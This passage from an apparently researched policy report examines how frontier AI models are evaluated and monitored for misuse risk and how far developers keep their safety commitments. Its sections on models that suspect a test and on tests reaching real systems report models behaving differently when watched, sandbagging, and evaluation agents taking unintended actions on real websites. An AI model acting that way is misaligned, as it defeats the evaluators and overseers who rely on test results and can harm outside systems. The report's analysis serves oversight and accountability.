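The result also depends on what the control group may use. Suppose 45% of volunteers succeed with the help of an open-weight model that is already available. The new model's uplift is then only five percentage points, and the developer would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect it reliably. Deciding what the control group may use therefore sets the baseline for measuring marginal risk.

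The EU code lists uplift studies as one optional method. This is understandable given their cost, but a company that relies only on automated tests has to guess how much its model would help a real attacker.

### What starts a new round

The draft NIST AI 800-1 recommends testing during training, after training, and when the model becomes part of a product. It says developers should consider testing more often if their forecasts are uncertain and the model might need stronger safeguards. It also says they should consider repeating the red-team exercise after adding safeguards. It does not specify how many months should pass between tests.

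The EU code divides evaluation into lighter tests and full assessments. The developer runs the lighter tests at "trigger points" that it chooses and justifies, such as reaching a certain amount of training computation. It must complete a full assessment before release, and another if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The reason might be further training, access to new tools, a serious incident involving a similar model, or a better method of testing. When the developer changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before customers receive the change.

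The largest developers have also published their own safety frameworks. The table includes Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026 version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| Framework | Regular evaluation or report | Events that call for another |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | During training, after it, and on integration into a product | New safeguards; uncertain forecasts call for more frequent tests |
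| EU general-purpose AI code | Before release; an updated report every six months for a developer's most capable models | Material changes to the model or its use, serious incidents, better test methods |
| Anthropic | Risk report every three to six months | Release of a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI | Before the release of each frontier model | New features such as fine-tuning, release of the weights, or an unexpectedly capable update |
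| Google DeepMind | Before the first release of a new frontier model | A later version with meaningful new abilities or much better performance |

Some earlier frameworks were more specific about when to test. Google DeepMind's first one, from May 2024, aimed for a test after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. An outsider with the company's records could check such numbers more easily than a judgement that a change is "significant". But computing power is a poor guide to any particular dangerous skill, so a model could gain one without reaching a numerical trigger.

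Under the EU code, a developer can skip the six-month update if the model has not changed or if it will release a more capable one within a month. It can also do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. A model sold before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can serve as the model for comparison without a full assessment if the developer knows it well and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The August 2027 deadline for older models also applies to these duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

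### How much changes in six months

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. It expresses that length as the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that the horizon on its largely software-based tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. Over *t* months, it therefore grows by a factor of

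2^(*t*/3.6).

The length of task that models can complete grows by a factor of about 1.8 in three months, 3.2 in six months and 10 in a year. At this rate, if the best public model can complete a 27-hour task today, its successor in six months could complete one of about 86 hours. Task length would grow by almost a fifth in twenty business days, which is enough time for most evaluations under the EU code.

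METR's figure describes the best models at each date. An unchanged model does not become more skilled over time, and every new model needs its own assessment unless an exception applies. The six-month rule for models already on sale is therefore less lax than the arithmetic suggests.

The interval between tests matters more while a model is still in development. If the developer schedules evaluations six months apart, the model could advance from one-day tasks to three-day tasks between tests, while staff are using it. Threat models and tests also go out of date. A threat model written a year before release may describe an attacker who needs help with single steps, when the finished model can carry out the whole series of steps. A set of one-hour tasks can't distinguish between two models that complete all of them.

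### Comparing two versions

After release, much of the work is regression testing, which means checking that an update has not made something worse. Suppose the old version of a model correctly refuses 98% of a set of harmful prompts and the new version refuses 96%. The failure rate has doubled, but the change could be due to chance. If each version answers *n* prompts, a standard test is

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

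where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates and *p* is their average, here 97%.

With 1,000 prompts per version, *z* is about 2.6. Two equally safe versions would show a gap this large less than 1% of the time, so the developer should investigate. With 200 prompts per version, *z* is about 1.2, and two equally safe versions would show such a gap about a quarter of the time. A company that tests with 200 prompts could therefore truthfully report "no significant change" after its failure rate had doubled.

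Even with 1,000 prompts, a test that requires a *z* of 1.96 will miss a drop in the true rate from 98% to 96% about one time in four. Lowering the threshold would catch more declines but also cause more false alarms, which already add up for a company that runs many tests.

The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 1,000 prompts are 200 questions, each worded in five ways, they carry less information than 1,000 separate questions would. If the answers to rewordings of one question have a correlation of 0.5, *z* falls from 2.6 to 1.5, and the evidence is no longer convincing.

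### What a score refers to

NIST observed in a post on measurement science that many evaluations don't state precisely what they measured. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) address one part of the problem in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). They distinguish "benchmark accuracy", performance on the exact questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on all the similar questions the test is supposed to represent.

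For misuse, the measure that matters is nearly always generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions and not only those in the benchmark, because attackers write their own prompts. It is also less certain than benchmark accuracy, since a different sample of questions could have given a different result. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer may therefore find that an update is clearly worse on its 1,000 prompts but be unable to tell whether the update is worse in general.

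Keller and colleagues recommend considering a method that is common in other fields, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it gives every AI model an ability θ and every question a difficulty *b*, and estimates both from the results:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = θ − *b*.

Here *p* is the chance that the AI model answers the question correctly. The researchers tried the approach on 22 AI models and three public benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from a simple average and less uncertain, but it requires more assumptions about the data. It also showed that, for one set of science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A developer who relies on experts to say which dangerous tasks are hard could similarly misjudge how hard those tasks are for a model.

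The method can also separate differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. On two sets of logic and reasoning tasks, the models averaged about 83%, but they answered individual questions much more consistently on one set than on the other.

A 98% refusal rate could mean that 2% of harmful prompts always succeed, or that every harmful prompt succeeds about once in 50 tries. In the first case, repeating a refused prompt doesn't help an attacker, and the developer can look for what the successful prompts have in common. In the second, an attacker who sends one prompt 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. The developer can distinguish the two cases by running each prompt several times.

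### What NIST learned about monitoring

Tests before release cannot reproduce everything that happens in use, so NIST also studied how organisations monitor AI systems afterwards. The result is NIST AI 800-4, by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and a larger group of 157. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' comments and passages from the papers into six kinds of monitoring:

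| Kind of monitoring | Question | An unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable sets of correct answers to compare with |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Records scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Little knowledge of who uses it and why |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Models that behave differently when watched |
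| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Little tracking of violations of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No way to follow open-weight models after release |

The gap under compliance is the most relevant to misuse, because developers prohibit harmful uses in their terms of service. A workshop participant said that many organisations do not check whether customers have fine-tuned a model to produce sexual images of children. Large developers look for abusive accounts, but the firms that build products on their models may not.

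Some problems affected all six kinds. Participants complained of missing standards, high costs, too few trained staff and little incentive to share bad news. They also had not agreed on timing, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Nor had they settled which events should prompt a new evaluation, or whether a developer can stop testing a model once it has released a better one. Developers of open-weight models should keep testing old models, since copies stay in use.

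Rao and colleagues recorded what practitioners believed, but they did not measure how well anyone monitors. The workshops and papers also date from before July 2025, when far fewer agents were in use. Their work is a good list of what needs research, but it gives developers little help in choosing a method.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested comparing earlier risk assessments with what happened after similar models were released. This requires no new research and is one of the few ways to check whether evaluations predict what happens after release. If a developer's tests predicted that a model would give hackers no useful help, and investigators later found hackers relying on it, the developer would know that its tests were too weak.

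### Models that suspect a test

An evaluation is informative only if the model behaves the same way in use, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and the figure may differ for tests of misuse.

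Suspicion does not prove that the model acts differently, but a small difference in behaviour could mislead the developer badly. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when it suspects a test and 94% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases but only 2% of real ones, then

measured refusal rate = 0.96 × 99% + 0.04 × 94% = 98.8%

actual refusal rate = 0.02 × 99% + 0.98 × 94% = 94.1%.

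The real failure rate is about five times the measured one. Testing more prompts would make the measured rate more precise but would not correct the error.

A model could also hide an ability by deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The EU code requires evaluators to minimise this risk, for example by fine-tuning the model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators can also check whether the model's written reasoning mentions a possible test, though a model may detect signs of a test without mentioning them. It is probably more useful to make test prompts resemble real requests and to compare the results with findings from monitoring after release.

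### Tests that reached real systems

Realistic tests can also be dangerous. To test hacking skills, evaluators let a model attack a simulated network, and in 2026 several such tests reached real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described cases in which the developer had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

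Besides harming outsiders, this undermines the evaluation's result. Evaluators may no longer know which system the model attacked or where it found an answer. They also cannot easily tell whether the model would have attacked a target it had identified as real. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

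Cutting the model off from the internet was a sensible response, but it gives the model more evidence that it is in a test, such as invented companies and websites that don't load. Evaluators can reduce this conflict between safety and realism by building detailed copies of real services inside a closed network, which costs more, and by having people watch the tests as they run. For the most dangerous skills, a somewhat artificial test is better than one that could damage real systems, such as a hospital's.

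### What outside evaluators can see

A developer has reasons to want a reassuring result, so outsiders' access matters. Four arrangements differ in what evaluators see and who controls publication.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
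| US government | Models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | The government decides, and has recently published little |
| Independent evaluators under the EU code | The most capable version on sale, its written reasoning if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards | The developer can normally delay findings by no more than 30 business days |

Anthropic announced METR's access in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and compared METR's staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI described its agreements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

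Evaluators inside a company can learn things that a test of the finished model would not show, such as which results worried the staff. They can also follow a model throughout its development, which addresses a complaint by a participant in NIST's workshops that outside evaluations are often "one-off events". But METR appears in both companies' arrangements, which suggests that few organisations can do the work. In addition, METR and Apollo are best known for studying what AI agents do on their own, so their presence is weaker evidence about safeguards against criminals.

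The EU code gives outsiders firmer protection on paper. Signatories must provide free access, publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and not retaliate against those who follow the rules. They may not train models on the test data without permission. Independent evaluators must take part in the full assessment unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the signatory searches early and finds nobody qualified. The last exception is necessary while evaluators are scarce, but a company could use it to avoid independent evaluation by searching half-heartedly.

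Governments have an advantage in evaluating risks from chemical, biological and cyber weapons because they hold secret knowledge of the threats. Under agreements that NIST (2026) announced in May, evaluators from across the US government can take part in tests, including in classified settings. NIST said that more than ten agencies had by then joined the task force that coordinates them.

Developers take part voluntarily. A June 2026 executive order, cited in a letter about the testing centre (Senator Budd's office, 2026), called for giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, argued that the administration's use of export controls had in practice turned the voluntary arrangement into a licensing system.

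Thirty days leaves little time to fix a serious fault. The EU code considers 20 business days, or four weeks, suitable for most evaluations, so even a developer that hands over its model at the earliest date would have about two days left before the planned release. The government's tests can therefore prevent harm only if the developer is willing to postpone the release.

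## Whether developers follow the misuse and evaluation recommendations

Nearly all the largest Western developers have promised to test their models and guard them against misuse, and most have published a policy for doing so. Far fewer report how well their safeguards work, and outsiders have rarely checked whether a company follows its own policy.

The evidence comes in four grades. A signature shows only that a company agreed to a text. In a published policy, the company states what it intends to do, so readers can compare that with what it later does. A company's report on its own practice, such as red-team results, is its own account of what it has done. In an outside check, someone independent examines the model or the company's records, so the finding does not depend on the company's own account.

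### Signatures

Sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including promises to red-team their models, protect their weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. In May 2024, 16 companies, nine of which had also signed the White House commitments, agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the British government. Four more joined later. According to Freshfields, each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

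The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice followed in 2025. Of the 13 developers covered by *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), seven had signed it in full: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. xAI signed the safety and security chapter, which contains the duties on misuse and evaluation, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs had not signed either.

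Signing a commitment does not ensure that a developer will keep it. Mistral signed the EU code in full and made the Seoul commitments, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among the signatories without a published safety framework. Mistral may have given a framework privately to the EU's AI Office, as the code requires, but in Seoul it promised to publish one.

### Published policies

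According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories have published a framework. Mistral, 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have not. The other two are IBM, which has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored companies' commitments in the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% for a criterion it never mentions and 100% for one it meets in full. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than firm promises. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

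Standards from the nuclear industry are demanding for a young field, and the researchers call them aspirational. But a company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from its competitors' frameworks would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could avoid much of the shortfall if they chose to.

The companies scored between 10% and 40% on safeguards against misuse, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scoring highest. Most frameworks list measures such as monitoring outputs but don't specify which ones apply at which level of danger. None sets a measurable target, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, so it is unclear how often a safeguard could fail before a company had broken its commitment.

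The frameworks vary more on evaluation. Only Anthropic scored 100% for how precisely it said when it would test, because its policy then had triggers based on both time and computing power. It has since dropped the computing trigger. The South Korean company Naver scored 90% for promising tests every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance. Seven of the 12 scored 10% or less.

Monitoring is even weaker, with nine companies scoring 10% or less on watching for new kinds of risk after release. Stelling and colleagues also found that none of the 12 companies had promised not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators, and that seven did not mention internal audits.

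### Companies' reports of their own practice

Three groups of researchers have scored what companies say they do. The earliest evidence comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed last, scored 13%.

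Scores on the promises closest to misuse were much lower. Red-teaming averaged 35%. Seven companies showed that they red-teamed their models internally and eight showed that they used outside red-teamers, but only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the risks named in the commitment. Rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws averaged 34%, and half the companies scored zero. Protecting model weights scored lowest, with an average that the paper gives as both 17% and 23%, apparently because Palantir gets no credit in one calculation and full marks in the other.

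The overall average is also somewhat generous. Companies that make no images or sound received full scores on the questions about marking them, and without those questions the average falls to about 47%. All 16 companies also got credit for joining a safety forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government, though membership is closer to signing another commitment than to adopting a practice.

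Wan and colleagues used a broader test, with 100 indicators of what a developer discloses about its main model. Companies scored about 41 points on average. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged, so the fall partly reflects a harder test. Some of the fall also reflects less disclosure. Only seven companies prepared their own reports, compared with 14 the year before, and a few had stopped disclosing information they used to share.

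On average, companies met 32% of the indicators on risks, 37% of those on safeguards built into the model, and 43% of those on monitoring after release, such as bug bounties and misuse reporting. Eight of the 13 companies listed their safeguards, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well the safeguards worked. None released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat those tests. Four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

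The most recent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, including company documents, press reports, benchmark results and answers to a questionnaire. Each expert graded only some subjects and chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

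The index's "risk assessment" grade covers dangerous-capability tests, uplift trials and outside testing, so it is the best available measure of whether companies follow the recommendations on evaluation. The index has no separate grade for misuse safeguards, but the experts considered some of them under "current harms", together with privacy and military use.

| Company | Red-teaming (Wang, to 2024) | Model safeguards (Wan, 2025) | Monitoring (Wan, 2025) | Whole safety framework (Stelling, 2025) | Risk assessment (Future of Life Institute, 2026) |
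|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 80% | 57% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 100% | 80% | 71% | 33% | C+ |
| Google | 67% | 40% | 43% | 20% | C+ |
| Meta | 67% | 0% | 29% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 33% | 60% | 57% | 18% | Not graded |
| Microsoft | 33% | Not scored | Not scored | 18% | Not graded |
| IBM | 0% | 80% | 100% | None published | Not graded |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 0% | 0% | 16% | D− |
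| Mistral | Not a signatory | 20% | 43% | None published | F |
| DeepSeek | Not a signatory | 20% | 0% | None published | F |
| Alibaba | Not a signatory | 0% | 0% | None published | F |
| Z.ai | Not a signatory | Not scored | Not scored | None published | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI are at or near the top of every column, and xAI and the Chinese developers are near the bottom wherever researchers scored them. The researchers drew on many of the same public documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent assessments would be.

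### Careful companies that say little

Suppose one developer carries out 18 of 20 recommended practices but describes only 6 in public, and another carries out 8 and describes them all. A researcher who scored them from their websites would give the first 30% and the second 40%.

Something similar may explain xAI's scores. Its framework sets out five steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, the most detailed published example that Stelling and colleagues found. This helped xAI score 22% on identifying risks, twice Amazon's score. But xAI scored 5% on treating those risks, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Amazon got the highest score for protecting model weights, 74%, after publishing nearly three pages of details such as the encryption standards it uses. Those details are useful, but they cannot show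 how well Amazon's defences would withstand a skilled thief.

IBM's results are even harder to reconcile. Wang and colleagues gave it zero for red-teaming, based on evidence up to the end of 2024, and the second study gave it 100% for disclosing risks in 2025. IBM may have improved, but it also prepared its own report for the second study, whereas Wang and colleagues had to search for evidence themselves.

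The researchers acknowledge most of this. Wang and colleagues note that only one of the eight White House commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have fulfilled the other seven without disclosing it. Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework exists to let outsiders hold a company to account, so a company with good private practices should write them down. This is a sound reason to use the score as a measure of accountability, but it does not make a low score good evidence of careless practice.

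Some choices of indicator are also open to dispute. Two of the Future of Life Institute's ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. A developer can reasonably reject that call and still test its models well. Wan and colleagues concede that their indicators may reflect American ideas of oversight and miss how Chinese companies report to their government. Stelling and colleagues did their work at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company they ranked third.

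### How companies responded

Wan and colleagues invited 23 companies to take part, but most did not. One replied that it was not an AI developer, and another that its staff were too busy. A third said that such transparency did not suit a firm that sells to businesses, which is a weak excuse, since the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

The researchers sent a draft to all 13 companies they scored and gave them a week to respond. On average, companies corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators, which raised the average score by nearly ten points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. These exchanges fixed omissions, but they also mean that a company that can spare staff for the index can improve its score without changing how it handles its models.

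Several companies have publicly said they kept their White House promises, but Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of these claims. Meta counted its published model documentation as sharing information with other companies and governments, but the researchers gave credit for such sharing only when it went beyond what a company had made public. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty programme but did not say that it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic made its claims easier to judge by publishing a page that lists what it has done about each of its commitments.

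Five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 questionnaire: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. This was the first time since the index began that xAI did not answer.

### Outside checks

Outsiders have tested particular models and safeguards, and evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Checks on whether a company follows its own policy are much rarer. The Future of Life Institute had to assume that official reports were truthful, and neither Wang's group nor Wan's inspected any company's records.

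Outsiders don't need special access to see that a developer has broken a promise about something public. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's threshold. The final version, published in August, had no such thresholds.

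Developers' commitments about their internal practices need outside auditing. Anthropic's framework now provides for third-party audits, which the Future of Life Institute counts among the company's strengths. Among the 2025 frameworks, only OpenAI's and G42's described any outside verification of safeguards against misuse, and both left it to the company's discretion.

### Duties to disclose

NIST's seventh objective, on disclosure, is voluntary, and no agency collects the reports it recommends. Other instruments go further.

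| Instrument | What the developer discloses | Who sees it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1, Objective 7 | Regular reports on how it manages misuse risk; confirmed incidents | The public and incident databases | None |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Answers to a questionnaire from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | The public | None |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Its safety framework and a report on each of its most capable models | The AI Office; the public sees summaries only where they help to manage the risk | Fines under the AI Act since August 2026 |
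| California's SB 53 | Its safety framework and a report with each new frontier model | The public, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is the most useful of these to an outsider. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Its report on each new model must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and the part outside evaluators played. The developer must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, but the public cannot see these summaries.

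The law therefore allows courts to enforce a developer's published policy and punish the developer for breaking it. This gives developers a reason to write vague rules, which are harder to break. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a developer had violated a framework that promises "appropriate" safeguards.

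The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI issued or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who can stop a release. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had not published a full framework by June 2026.

The Hiroshima reports are easier to compare because every company answers the same questions. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, and the OECD published an analysis of their answers in September 2025. But the answers are self-reported, and nobody verifies them.

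### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic revised one of the industry's best-known voluntary promises. Its May 2025 policy had committed it to pause training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Stelling and colleagues gave this commitment 50%, the joint highest score for a promise to stop. But the same policy said Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small.

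The new version dropped Anthropic's promise to pause even if other developers did not. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research at the frontier. In place of the promise, it offered more disclosure, including the regular risk reports.

The Future of Life Institute's experts called such revisions a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse its own. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar pledges, in some cases making them conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

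Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a pause by one company would not remove the danger from its competitors' models. But the old promise was valuable because it did not depend on what other companies did. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, under which a company that cannot keep a model's risks below its thresholds must not develop or deploy it, whatever its competitors do. A company can avoid openly contradicting those commitments by changing the thresholds, since it sets them itself.

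SB 53's duty to explain changes may not apply to a revision like this one. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 to meet the Californian law, and Stelling and colleagues judged it less comprehensive than the voluntary policy. If only the compliance framework is binding, a developer can make modest commitments there and put more ambitious ones in a voluntary policy that it can rewrite whenever it likes. Anthropic explained its revision, although the law probably did not require it to.

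By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had also expressed support. The Future of Life Institute points out that each wanted leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None offered to pause before the others, and none defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it was over.
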